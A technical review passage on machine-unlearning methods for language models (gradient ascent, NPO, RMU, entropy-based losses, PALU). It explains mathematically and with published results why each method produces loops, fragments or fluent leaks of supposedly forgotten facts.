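Ling and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy, their own Retain-Anchored Attraction (RA²), which moves the model's activations on forget-set text toward nearby activations from retain-set text. GA provides no such target. They added this to GA together with a second term that held activations on retain text in place. Zephyr's accuracy on harmless questions preceded by a WMDP question rose from 25.7% to 44.5%, while its accuracy on WMDP itself fell from 31.6% to 28.4%. Because both terms were added at once, the improvement does not isolate the effect of the target.

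### Does gradient ascent end in noise?

Yin and colleagues write that the model degenerates to "noise output" under GA, which suggests gibberish instead of loops. If they mean a flat distribution, the squeezing effect would be the wrong explanation for GA's end state.

Part of the disagreement is over terminology. Li and colleagues describe GA's output as "random listings of words", but their example is the word "always" repeated. Descriptions like these are too loose to identify a characteristic output pattern.

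But GA sometimes produces fragments. Asked which pigment makes plants green, Ling and colleagues' GA model answered "The ;. ( ; @ @ ;". Counted like the earlier samples, this has eight tokens, five of them distinct, and a longest run of 2, almost the same profile as SCRUB's fragments. When they put a note about biosecurity before the same question, the same model wrote "The" and then line breaks, which looks like a loop.

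The squeezing effect is compatible with both flat and peaked distributions. The distribution can still be flat if a run stops early, or at positions where many tokens are nearly as likely as the top one. The GA model that Xu and colleagues tested had forgotten very little, so the rise in entropy they reported for existing methods is consistent with this early stage. Fragments can also come from a peaked distribution if a different token is nearly certain at each step.

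Ling and colleagues' likelihood scores at least rule out a nearly uniform distribution. Their log-probabilities and perplexities together imply that the correct answers averaged 7.7 words. They also imply that the log-probability per word was about −57 in one test and −61 in the other for GA, and −87 and −98 for GradDiff. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary of either model they studied would give every token a log-probability between about −10 and −12. Unless the average word consisted of five or more tokens, the GA model gave ordinary words far less probability than a uniform distribution would.

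These scores do not show that one token had most of the probability, because several hundred unusual tokens could have shared it. The missing measurement is the entropy of a GA model's next-token distribution at fixed positions throughout training. If the squeezing effect determines the end state, that entropy should rise, peak and then fall toward zero. If it rises and stays high, the papers that describe the result as noise are right.

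## Why negative preference optimization produces near-certain predictions

Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the same answers as gradient ascent (GA), but its effect on an answer weakens as that answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues designed NPO in 2024 to prevent GA's collapse, and it often leaves models more fluent than GA does. But when Chen and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge, two of their models assigned nearly all the probability to a single first token. NPO's gradient shows how both results are possible.

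### How the push weakens

For one forget-set answer, let $r = p_\theta(y \mid x) / p_0(y \mid x)$ be its current probability relative to the original model. Its NPO loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$. Since $\nabla r = r\,\nabla \log p_\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\beta r^{\beta - 1}}{1 + r^\beta}\,\nabla r = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

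The last factor is GA's gradient, so NPO multiplies it by a weight $W = 2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$. If the answer's log-probability has fallen by $d$ nats, then $r = e^{-d}$ and

$$W = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta d}}.$$

At the start, $r$ and $W$ are both 1, and the two methods take the same step. To compare their later steps, suppose that each GA step lowers the answer's log-probability by one nat and each NPO step lowers it by $W$ nats. Approximating the sum of the steps with an integral, NPO needs about $\frac{1}{2}\left(d + \frac{e^{\beta d} - 1}{\beta}\right)$ steps to lower the log-probability by $d$ nats. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

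| Fall in log-probability (nats) | Weight | GA steps | NPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | 760 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | 110,000 |

NPO takes about twice as long as GA to lower the log-likelihood of the forget data by 20 nats, and 15 times as long to lower it by 50. The drop grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

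Zhang and colleagues proved a result of this form for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels: the distance of the weights from their starting point grows linearly under GA and logarithmically under NPO. The proof requires the forget-set examples to overlap very little, so that a step on one barely affects the others. That condition is unlikely to hold for a language model, because it uses the same weights for every prompt and its forget-set answers share many words. The theorem also has no bearing on which of many rival tokens gains probability, because with only two labels, any probability taken from one must go to the other.

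In experiments that removed 1% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO was much more stable than GA. GA reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, whereas NPO settled at a plateau.

### Why a slower push can still end in collapse

At each position, NPO changes the logits in the same direction as GA but scales the change by the answer's weight $W$. The squeezing effect therefore still occurs, but more slowly.

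NPO may be hardly slower than GA on short answers. In the earlier example, five GA steps cut the probability of "Baku" from 0.70 to 0.02 and raised "Lima" to 0.91. If "Baku" were the entire answer, its log-probability would have fallen by only 3.6 nats, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight would still be about 0.82. NPO would therefore need barely more than five steps to produce the same near-certain prediction. In a 20-token answer, the same fall at every token would total about 71 nats, and the weight would be only 0.0016. NPO therefore slows after a much smaller fall in log-probability per token on long answers than on short ones.

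Even in a long answer, log-probability can fall unevenly across tokens. The loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, so $W$ is the same whether 20 tokens fall by 2.5 nats each or ten tokens fall by 5 nats each. A fall of 5 nats leaves a token with a probability below 0.007, and the squeezing effect could make another token nearly certain at that position while the rest of the sentence stays intact.

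NPO also has no natural stopping point. Its loss, unlike GA's, can't fall below zero, but it approaches zero only as $r$ does. The formula doesn't indicate when the answer has become as unlikely as it would be in a model never trained on it.

The protection can be weaker still when the model sees each answer only once. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps with four examples per step, or 560 examples in all, and report a forget set of 3,668. Unless examples repeated, the model had not trained on any answer before reaching it, so an answer's weight could be below 1 only if steps on other examples had already made that answer less likely.

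The second is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, and they point out that this makes its updates insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If the weights of all the forget-set answers shrink together, the division can restore some of the lost step size. Their theorem assumes plain gradient descent, which has no such rescaling. A retain term limits the problem because AdamW then rescales the combined gradient, and the retain term makes up more of each step as $W$ shrinks.

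### Fluent answers that keep the fact

If the push away from an answer fades early enough, a model can write good English and still reveal that answer. Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, writes her books in. Before unlearning, its answer was that she typically writes them in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, its greedy answer was "She mainly writes in English."

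The benchmark scores made this look like substantial forgetting. The probability score for the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE fell from 1.00 to 0.20. TOFU's probability score is a geometric mean over tokens, so the fall is about 2.8 nats per token. If the reference answer has about 18 tokens, the total is 50 nats, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is 0.013. NPO was barely training against this answer anymore, yet the model still produced "English". Most of the fall could have come from other words, such as "typically" and "to reach a global audience".

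English is an easy guess for an author's language, so one answer is weak evidence. Li and colleagues also had a language model rate how close in meaning the answers were to the original ones. NPO's answers were considerably closer than a retrained model's and scored only slightly below the original model's most likely alternatives, which are largely paraphrases.

The probabilities during training are consistent with this. Under NPO, those likely alternatives gained probability and kept it, so probability moved from one wording of the fact to others. Under GA, the alternatives later lost the probability they had gained. These measurements are for whole answers, so they do not show the entropy at any one token. For example, the model could have given "English" a probability near 1 while spreading probability across several ways to begin the sentence.

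As a remedy, Li and colleagues add the model's own likely answers to the forget set. With this change, the likely alternatives lost probability throughout training. When 10% of TOFU was removed from the 1B model, the combined score for utility and fluency was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for NPO. Text can evidently stay readable even when unlearning also makes paraphrases less likely.

The retain term probably matters more for readability. Zhang and colleagues varied its weight when removing 10% of TOFU and found that forget quality improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2 but had declined at 5. They suggest that the retain term preserves sentence templates while NPO removes the facts. Their examples fit this explanation, since models trained with NPO and a retain term wrote fluent sentences with incorrect details about forgotten authors. The researchers set the weight to 5 when removing 50% of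 TOFU and to 12 when removing 90%.

### Repeated sentences

NPO garbled about 24% of the forget-set answers in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Their typical example repeated a grammatical sentence about discipline without moving on or stopping. One would expect the grammar to survive if NPO's push away from the forget-set answers faded before it destroyed ordinary wording.

NPO could cause repetition loops by making the model less likely to end an answer. Chat models end each answer with a special token. If the training data counts that token as part of every forget-set answer, NPO lowers its probability too, and the reductions add up because all the answers share it. A model that can't stop has to write something after its first sentence, and self-reinforcement makes a copy of that sentence likely, especially under greedy decoding. A retain term would work against this by training the model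 to end its other answers normally.

This explanation is untested, but a simple check would be to give the original and unlearned models the same complete sentence and compare the probability each assigns to the end token. A much lower probability in the unlearned model would support the explanation. If the probabilities were similar, self-reinforcement or the loss of alternative continuations would be a more likely cause.

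### Varied junk from a near-certain model

Chen and colleagues' NPO models produced much worse text. The researchers describe Zephyr-7B's output on a hazardous question as long runs of punctuation and nonsensical tokens. On a harmless question about economic growth, the same model wrote "Solution: The, and, in a,". Yi-34B produced strings of placeholder tokens, including the markers that some models use for filling gaps in code.

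The Zephyr answer has ten tokens, seven of them distinct (a share of 0.70), and its longest run of one token is 2. Near-certain predictions are at least as plausible an explanation for this junk as the high-entropy ones those counts suggest, because Zephyr's first-token predictions were confident after NPO. The loss acts separately at each position, with the correct earlier words as input, so a different wrong token can become the most likely at each one. Chen and colleagues measured only the first token, however, so later predictions may have been less certain.

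It is less clear why a model would favor placeholder tokens, which never appear in ordinary text. A placeholder starts with a tiny probability, so training directly raises its logit only slightly. One possible explanation is that each training step moves the final activation away from the direction associated with the token to forget. After many steps against ordinary words, the activation may no longer align with any of them, and a token the model has hardly ever trained on could become the most likely prediction. No measurement confirms this, but researchers could look for the effect by tracking the average logit of the placeholder tokens during training.

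A higher learning rate may also have contributed to Yi's damage. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ for Yi, more than eight times the $7 \times 10^{-6}$ they used for Zephyr, and Yi lost 31 percentage points on MMLU. However, the learning rate alone can't account for this loss, because they trained Qwen2.5-14B at $7 \times 10^{-5}$ and it lost only 5.5 points.

That damage extended well beyond the hazardous topics. Across 3,000 prompts of each kind, the ROUGE-1 word overlap between the NPO model's answers and the original Yi's was 0.019 on WMDP and 0.016 on MMLU. Chen and colleagues write that NPO "occasionally introduces minor formatting artifacts" on a harmless prompt. An overlap of 0.016 seems too low to fit that description, because two sensible answers to the same question normally share many common words.

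### A larger forget set in a multimodal model

Cai and colleagues used NPO to make LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images, forget some of the 500 fictional characters in the MLLMU benchmark. The model's output was mostly readable after they removed 10% of the characters, but badly garbled after they removed 15%. They trained once through the forget set, without a retain term, and set $\beta$ to 0.4.

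Their readability score is the average probability, in percent, that a classifier gives to an answer being clean text.

| Questions about | GA, 10% | GA, 15% | NPO, 10% | NPO, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters to forget | 83.7 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 50.8 |
| Characters to retain | 81.3 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| Real people | 87.8 | 0.0 | 91.2 | 51.0 |

NPO did less damage than GA at both sizes. At 15%, though, the NPO model did equally badly on all three groups of questions, so the damage was general. It scored 7.1% on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten characters, compared with 28.0% before the model had learned about any of them. It must often have failed to name an option at all.

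Cai and colleagues also plotted the next-token probabilities for individual answers. In one answer from the 10% experiment, NPO preserved the ordinary word "person" but left some probability on "civil", the token that revealed the private fact. This resembles the fluent leak about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. In an answer from the 15% experiment, both GA and NPO came to "predict rare or irrelevant tokens", a description that fits either peaked or flat predictions.

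NPO slowed less than these settings would suggest, because the model trained on each answer only once and that step can't reduce its own weight. With $\beta = 0.4$, the weight drops to 0.036 once an answer has lost 10 nats, but every answer got a large update unless earlier steps had already lowered its probability. The larger forget set also increased the number of steps by 50%, with no retain term to repair the model's predictions of the words that all the answers share.

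Cai and colleagues' own method gives GA a target for the probability it removes. They show the original model the same question with photographs of five unrelated people, average its predictions, and train the unlearned model toward that average. At the 15% size, this raised the readability score on forget-set questions from 0.0 with GA alone to 93.2. The improvement suggests that much of the garbling occurred because GA had no target.

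A model can also lose much of what it should remember and still write readable text. On CLEAR, another benchmark of pictured characters, NPO's readability score was above 93 for both the forget and retain sets, but the model correctly named only 0.8% of the people it was supposed to remember. In the printed examples, it called two different people "Adetoun Davis". Two examples are too few to establish that the model collapsed onto one name, but they show what such a collapse would look like in fluent prose.

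### Lowering entropy on purpose

Some researchers have made low entropy a goal. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, were concerned that a model might pass a test with greedy decoding and then reveal forgotten information when someone sampled from it. They added a term that lowers the entropy of predictions on the forget set. In outline, the NPO version is

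$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H_t\right],$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$ of the answer, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. As entropy falls, sampled answers come to resemble the greedy one.

The added term rewards certainty about any token, sensible or not. If the most likely tokens form a proper sentence, a more certain model will write that sentence more reliably, as normal chat models already do. Near-zero entropy therefore doesn't fully explain the nonsense from Chen and colleagues' models. Unlearning must also have made the wrong tokens most likely.

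*Leak@$k$*, which tested this version of NPO, criticizes unlearning methods more broadly for leaking under repeated sampling. Lower entropy would reduce this leakage if it made each sample less likely to reveal the fact. If a model reveals the fact in 5% of its samples, the chance of at least one leak in 64 samples is $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$. Sharpening the distribution until only 0.1% of samples reveal it would reduce that chance to about 6%.

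But sharpening favors whichever answer is already most likely. If 60% of samples reveal the fact, the same term could raise that share to nearly 100%. The NPO term might not prevent this, because it only lowers the probability of the recorded wording. A model could become almost certain of "She mainly writes in English". Its output would then have very low entropy and perfect grammar, but nearly every sample would leak the fact.

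## Why representation misdirection flattens predictions

Representation misdirection (RMU) raised first-token entropy on hazardous prompts in all four models that Chen and colleagues measured, even though its loss doesn't include the model's output probabilities. The loss only pulls the activations at one middle layer toward a fixed vector, so any flattening of the predictions must happen in the layers above.

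### From a forget prompt to the logits

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyzed this process mathematically and tested it on Zephyr-7B and other models. In Zephyr, they changed the weights of layers 5 to 7 and applied the forget loss at layer 7. When the trained model reads a question about a dangerous virus, the earliest layers work as before. Layers 5 to 7 then steer the activation at every token toward $cu$, where $u$ is the fixed unit vector and $c$ is 6.5.

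The later layers get all their information about the prompt from these activations. If every question about viruses produces nearly the same vector, the later layers can't distinguish between the questions. Their original training also didn't include vectors like $cu$.

The analysis assumes that RMU training works almost perfectly. For each token $i$ of a forget-set text,

$$h(x_i) = c\,u + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I),$$

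where $\varepsilon_i$ is a small random error with variance $\eta$. Let $g$ stand for all the layers above, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. Because the error is small, a linear approximation gives

$$z = W g(cu + \varepsilon) \approx W g(cu) + W J \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of $g$ at $cu$. A linear function of a normal variable is also normal, so

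$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\left(W g(cu),\; \eta\, W J J^\top W^\top\right).$$

The mean is the same for every forget prompt, and only the error term varies. Dang and colleagues conclude that RMU makes the logits random, which lowers the model's confidence, and that this low confidence leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They add that a larger $c$ could make the logits more random, because the variance of $cu$ is $c^2$ times the variance of $u$.

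### A constant prediction need not be flat

Researchers draw $u$ once, before training, but the last step treats it as if it kept changing. The variance of $u$ therefore describes differences between training runs, not the behavior of a finished model. Even separate runs would steer in similar directions, because the elements of $u$ start as random numbers between 0 and 1. They are all positive, so two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (where 1 means the same direction).

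If the errors were zero, the model would predict the same next-token distribution, the softmax of $W g(cu)$, at every position in forget-set text. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from their activations. When those activations are identical, the average is the same whatever the weights. This argument allows the distribution to give one token a probability of 0.99, and greedy decoding would produce a one-token loop even if the top probability were only 0.02.

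Dang and colleagues also use this lack of variation to explain why RMU models resist Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that adds a string of tokens to a prompt and uses the model's gradients to choose them. If the activations stay near $cu$ whatever the tokens, changing a token barely changes the output, so the gradient is almost no help in choosing tokens. But this explanation only works if the errors are close to zero, while the claim about random logits assumes they are large enough to affect the logits.

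To get a flat distribution, the argument needs another condition: the highest logits in $W g(cu)$ must be close together. This could happen if the final activation, computed from an unfamiliar vector, does not align strongly with any token's output weights. Suppose the logits then behave like $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. As long as $s$ is well below $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, the entropy is approximately

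$$H \approx \ln N - \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

With 32,000 tokens, the entropy is about 9.9 nats when $s$ is 1 and 8.4 nats when $s$ is 2. When $s$ is 20, far outside the formula's range, the top logit exceeds the next by about 4.7 on average. A lead of that size makes the top token about 110 times as likely as the runner-up. Logits that vary more from token to token make a prediction more peaked, so randomness alone can't explain flatness. However, Zephyr rescales each final activation before computing logits, which stops a very long $cu$ from producing enormous logits.

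Greedy decoding produces varied gibberish only if the errors are large enough to change which token has the highest logit at different positions. Small errors can do this only if the top logits are nearly tied. Sampling from a flat distribution gives varied text even without errors. Researchers could check the shape of the distribution by inserting $cu$ at layer 7 and reading the model's predictions.

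### Measured token confidence

To test the theory, Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They generated 30 tokens per answer with greedy decoding and recorded the highest logit at each step. After RMU, these logits were typically lower and closer together, with a roughly normal distribution.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top logit can fall without lowering the top probability. In the earlier four-city example, logits of 4.575, 0, 0 and 0 gave Baku a probability of 0.97. Subtracting 10 from all four would lower the top logit to −5.425 and leave every probability unchanged.

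The clustering is more informative, since a model whose predictions hardly vary should have top logits that hardly vary either. The normal shape would also make sense if the same token had the highest logit at most steps, because each token's logit is normally distributed under the theory. Other explanations are possible, but the measurement fits repetitive predictions at least as well as random ones.

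Chen and colleagues' entropy values are better evidence that RMU flattens predictions, although Zephyr's likeliest first token kept most of its probability.

### What Zephyr writes after RMU

The publicly released Zephyr RMU model produces both loops and senseless strings. It wrote "The", a blank line, "The" again, and then only line breaks when asked to name an influenza mutation that causes resistance to an antiviral drug. When asked how a feature of ARM processors affects exploit development, it began "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after". If each word and punctuation mark counts as a token, 15 of this answer's first 19 tokens are distinct (0.79), and no token appears more than twice in a row. The text then turned into "The" and blank lines, much like the influenza answer.

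Most of these words are among the most common in English. Sampling from a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens would instead produce mostly rare words and fragments. The outputs suggest that the model's predictions no longer depend on the question but still give common tokens higher probability. The predictions could be much flatter than normal and still be far from uniform.

Informal experiments on the same model support the idea that steering causes the incoherence. On hazardous prompts, the model's activations at the steered layer differed sharply from the original model's. When the experimenters removed the added direction from the activations, the model answered both questions in fluent English, though its answer about influenza was wrong. This result is stronger evidence than the logit analysis because the experimenters changed the suspected cause and observed the effect on the text.

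On harmless topics, RMU changes Zephyr much less. Dang and colleagues reported that the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.8% after unlearning, and Chen and colleagues found little change in its first-token entropy on MMLU prompts. Neither measurement tests whether longer answers stay coherent.

### The roles of the scale and the layer

The coefficient $c$ affects how closely the activations align with $u$. Suppose an activation has a length of 3 and is perpendicular to $u$, and training moves it halfway to $cu$. Its cosine similarity with $u$ would be 0.55 if $c$ were 2 and 0.91 if $c$ were 6.5. Dang and colleagues observed the same trend in Zephyr, where the similarities peaked near 1.0 at the larger values of $c$. Larger values also reduced accuracy further on WMDP, but significantly reduced it on MMLU as well.

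The right value of $c$ depends on the layer. With $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, forget-set activations were initially shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and their length did not change.

Training could in principle shrink a long activation to match the target, but it may have failed because shortening an activation is harder than lengthening one. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the trained layers can lengthen the activation by adding a large vector, but to shorten it they have to cancel what the earlier layers contributed, which differs from token to token.

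The paper's remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length to a multiple of each activation's original length. With a multiple of five at layer 7, Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions was 23.7%, compared with 28.8% under ordinary RMU and 63.7% before unlearning. MMLU accuracy fell 1.8 points further than under ordinary RMU, to 55.0%.

Even the adaptive version sometimes left the knowledge almost intact. In Yi-6B, it reduced biology accuracy from 64.8% to about 26% at layers 7 and 9, but only to 63.3% at layer 8.

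The choice of retain data mattered too. When Dang and colleagues replaced the usual Wikipedia text with harmless biology and cybersecurity documents, Adaptive RMU at layer 7 left Zephyr's biology accuracy at 62.6%. At layers 6 and 10, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell below 30%, but MMLU accuracy was also below 30% at layer 10 and barely above 30% at layer 6. The harmless documents shared many words with the forget set, which apparently made it hard for RMU to steer the model's representations of one kind of text without disturbing those of the other.

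An RMU model produces $cu$ only when something in the prompt triggers it, which helps explain how the model can garble one question and answer another about the same fact. When nothing triggers it, the later layers receive ordinary activations and can still produce the fact. Peleg and colleagues' RMU model, for example, revealed far more about the Challenger disaster once they added questions that left out the shuttle's name.

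### Training for maximum entropy

Some methods build flatness into the loss. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, train the model's predictions on forget-set text to match a uniform distribution. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prediction $p$ to the uniform distribution $U$, which gives each of $N$ tokens a probability of $1/N$:

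$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, U) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{1/N} = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \ln N \sum_i p_i = \ln N - H(p).$$

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. Since $\ln N$ is constant, lowering the loss is the same as raising the entropy. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the distribution is uniform, whereas the gradient ascent (GA) loss has no minimum.

The effect on the logits also differs from GA's. The slope of entropy with respect to a logit is

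$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\left(\ln p_i + H\right).$$

A step that raises entropy therefore lowers the logit of every token whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ (one divided by the effective number of tokens) and raises the logits of the others.

Suppose Baku, Lima, Oslo and Kuwait have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The threshold is 0.43. With a step size of 1, Baku's logit falls by 0.35, while the other three rise by 0.15, 0.13 and 0.06. The gap between Lima's and Oslo's logits grows by only 0.02, compared with 0.12 in the first step of GA. If Lima's probability later rose above the threshold, its logit would start to fall too, so Lima could not replace Baku as a near-certain answer.

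Yuan and colleagues chose the uniform target to imitate a model with random weights, which has no knowledge of the forget set. They applied the loss to both the questions and the answers, and added ordinary training on the retain set. In their experiments, they removed 10% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B-chat in five passes.

| Forget loss, with ordinary retain training | ROUGE on forget set | ROUGE on retain set |
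|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| GA (this combination is GradDiff) | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The maximum-entropy model could still identify a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, who was in the retain set, but its answers on the forget set were unreadable. After the second pass, its answer about the occupations of an author's parents began "CTRLpioletotoentertainrongovernMENT occupations of Hs". Later versions mixed English, German, Cyrillic letters and punctuation. These rare fragments and mixed alphabets are much closer to draws from a uniform distribution than RMU's strings of common English words are.

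The predictions were still not uniform. After each pass from the second to the fifth, the answer contained some form of the word "occupations", which was in the question. Unrelated draws from 32,000 tokens would almost never produce that pattern, so the model was still responding to the prompt.

The same method answered another question, about Takashi Nakamura's book titles, with one Cyrillic letter repeated hundreds of times. Yuan and colleagues show that a model with random weights answers that question with a loop of "depois", Portuguese for "afterwards". They presumably used greedy decoding, since sampling from a nearly flat distribution would essentially never repeat a token that often. The losses and model setups behind these examples make flat predictions much more likely than they were in GA's loops.

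The paper introduces token entropy, which measures the variety of tokens in a finished answer rather than the spread of the next-token distribution. An answer that repeats one letter has a token entropy of zero, even though training was pushing the next-token entropy toward its maximum.

TOFU's forget quality test does not detect this problem reliably. After the second pass, the model's answer was already garbled, but it met the usual threshold of 0.05 with a score of 0.29. By the fifth pass, the score had fallen to $2.4 \times 10^{-17}$, though the text had hardly changed. The answer probabilities used to calculate the score kept changing after the text had become unreadable.

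PDU, the constrained-optimization method from *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, also aims for a flat distribution, but its loss directly penalizes differences between the logits. PDU is named after the primal-dual algorithm it uses to balance forgetting against retention. Such an algorithm treats retention as a constraint and adjusts its weight during training, raising it when the model violates the constraint, so researchers don't have to tune a fixed retain weight by hand.

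### Flattening only the likeliest tokens

In January 2026, Zhai and colleagues argued that flattening the whole vocabulary is unnecessary because decoding mostly depends on a small number of likely tokens. Their method, PALU, takes the $K$ likeliest tokens under the original model and pulls their logits toward a common value $a$:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} (z_i - a)^2.$$

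The list of $K$ tokens stays fixed during training. PALU applies this loss only to the first few tokens of each name or phrase that carries sensitive information. It applies no loss to the rest of the phrase, on the assumption that a model that can't start the phrase won't finish it. For ordinary words, a KL term keeps the predictions close to the original model's. In the main experiments, $K$ was 5,000 and the loss covered the first three tokens.

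Their case against simply suppressing the target token rests on what happens to its rivals. They assume that the rivals keep the same probabilities relative to one another. If the target starts with probability $p_t$ and eventually falls to zero, a rival that started at $p_s$ ends at

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}.$$

In the four-city example, removing Baku this way would leave Lima with a probability of 0.67, Oslo with 0.27 and Kuwait with 0.07. Entropy would fall slightly, from 0.85 to 0.80 nats. In general, the final entropy is the entropy among the rivals alone, so suppression raises entropy only if the rivals are spread out enough.

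Zhai and colleagues' conclusion is right, but their assumption is too favorable to GA. Because of the squeezing effect, the most likely alternative gains more than its proportional share, so their argument is stronger than their derivation shows.

Experiments on TOFU suggest that $K$ can be much smaller than the vocabulary. Model utility collapsed when $K$ was 1, but a $K$ of 5,000 gave results close to those for the full vocabulary of Llama-2-7B. Token position also mattered. When 5% of the data was unlearned, forget quality was 0.71 when unlearning targeted the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, 0.63 when it targeted all tokens, and 0.11 when it targeted three tokens chosen at random.

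The common value $a$ is more puzzling, because Zhai and colleagues set it to the average of all the model's logits. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with symmetrically spread logits, about 16,000 are above the average. If PALU pulled the top 5,000 down to the average and left the others alone, about 11,000 tokens that were originally less likely would rank above them. The distribution would be fairly flat and would favor unsuitable tokens. If PALU's answers are readable, training must either stop short of this point or affect so few positions that the rest of the sentence stays intact.

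### Flat predictions in readable text

Zhai and colleagues measured fluency on the forget set with a gibberish classifier that gives more readable text a higher score. These results are for removing 5% of TOFU.

| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Retain model | 0.889 | 0.886 |
| PALU | 0.812 | 0.866 |
| NPO | 0.812 | 0.853 |
| PDU | 0.483 | 0.811 |

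PALU produced text about as readable as that of NPO, which has no entropy target. PDU, which aims for a flat distribution over the full vocabulary, produced much less readable text on Llama-2-7B but nearly matched the others on Llama-3.1-8B. The objective alone evidently doesn't determine whether the text breaks down. The readability of PDU's output also varied widely in Peleg and colleagues' experiments.

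Part of the explanation is probably how flat the predictions became, which these scores do not measure. Another part may be where they flattened. In "writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", spreading probability across genres at "Historical" would leave the grammar intact, but sampling from a flat distribution at "in" or "the" would break it, whatever information the model retained about the author.

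PALU's design protects these ordinary words. On average, only about 28% of the tokens in TOFU's 5% forget set carry sensitive information, and PALU applies its entropy loss only to the beginning of each sensitive phrase. A uniform target over the full vocabulary suppresses function words at positions where they are the expected choice, and PALU's KL term protects those positions. Zhai and colleagues credit some of PALU's fluency to leaving unlikely tokens alone, arguing that flattening the full vocabulary suppresses the function words among them, but a uniform target raises the probability of unlikely tokens.

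The ablation experiments do not show which restriction matters more for grammar, because they measure forget quality and model utility but not fluency. Printed examples give some evidence that position matters. Some answers from Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO) were garbled only where the sensitive information would have appeared, because TPO suppresses only the sensitive tokens. TPO has no entropy target, so this garbling need not come from a flat distribution.

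RMU offers no such protection. Its forget loss steers the activation at every token of a forget-set text, including the tokens before ordinary words like "in" and "the". When the steering succeeds, the later layers lose the context they need to predict both the fact and the ordinary words around it. That would explain why RMU's answers become ungrammatical even though its predictions are much less flat than a uniform distribution.

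## What each signature shows about the damage

A signature describes a model's predictions on one set of prompts. It does not show whether the damage extends to other topics, which part of the model causes it, or whether the weights still contain the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Each of these questions needs its own evidence, because a model can write nonsense on every topic and still retain that knowledge.

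### How far the damage reaches

The most direct test compares answers on unrelated topics before and after unlearning, which Chen and colleagues did for both methods on Yi-34B. In the table below, ROUGE-1 is the word overlap already given for NPO, ROUGE-L counts only shared words in the same order, and BERTScore uses another language model to compare meanings.

| Prompts | Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
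|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | RMU | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.785 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.698 |
| MMLU | RMU | 0.249 | 0.151 | 0.770 |
| MMLU | NPO | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.684 |

The RMU model's answers shared more words with the original model's on MMLU than on WMDP, as one would expect if RMU mostly affected hazardous topics. The NPO model's answers shared almost no words with the original's on either kind of prompt.

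RMU's score of 0.249 still looks low for a model that lost less than two points of MMLU accuracy. But two good answers to the same question can use quite different words, and the comparison has no baseline for how much two answers from the original model overlap. BERTScore is a poor guide here because RMU's answers to hazardous questions, many of them garbled, scored as slightly closer to the original model's than RMU's fluent answers to MMLU questions did.

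Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether an answer came from the original model or the unlearned one. They trained it on answers to 2,900 questions from each benchmark, then tested it on answers to 355 new questions from each and to ordinary chat requests from the UltraChat dataset. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | RMU, UltraChat | NPO, lowest of the three |
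|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
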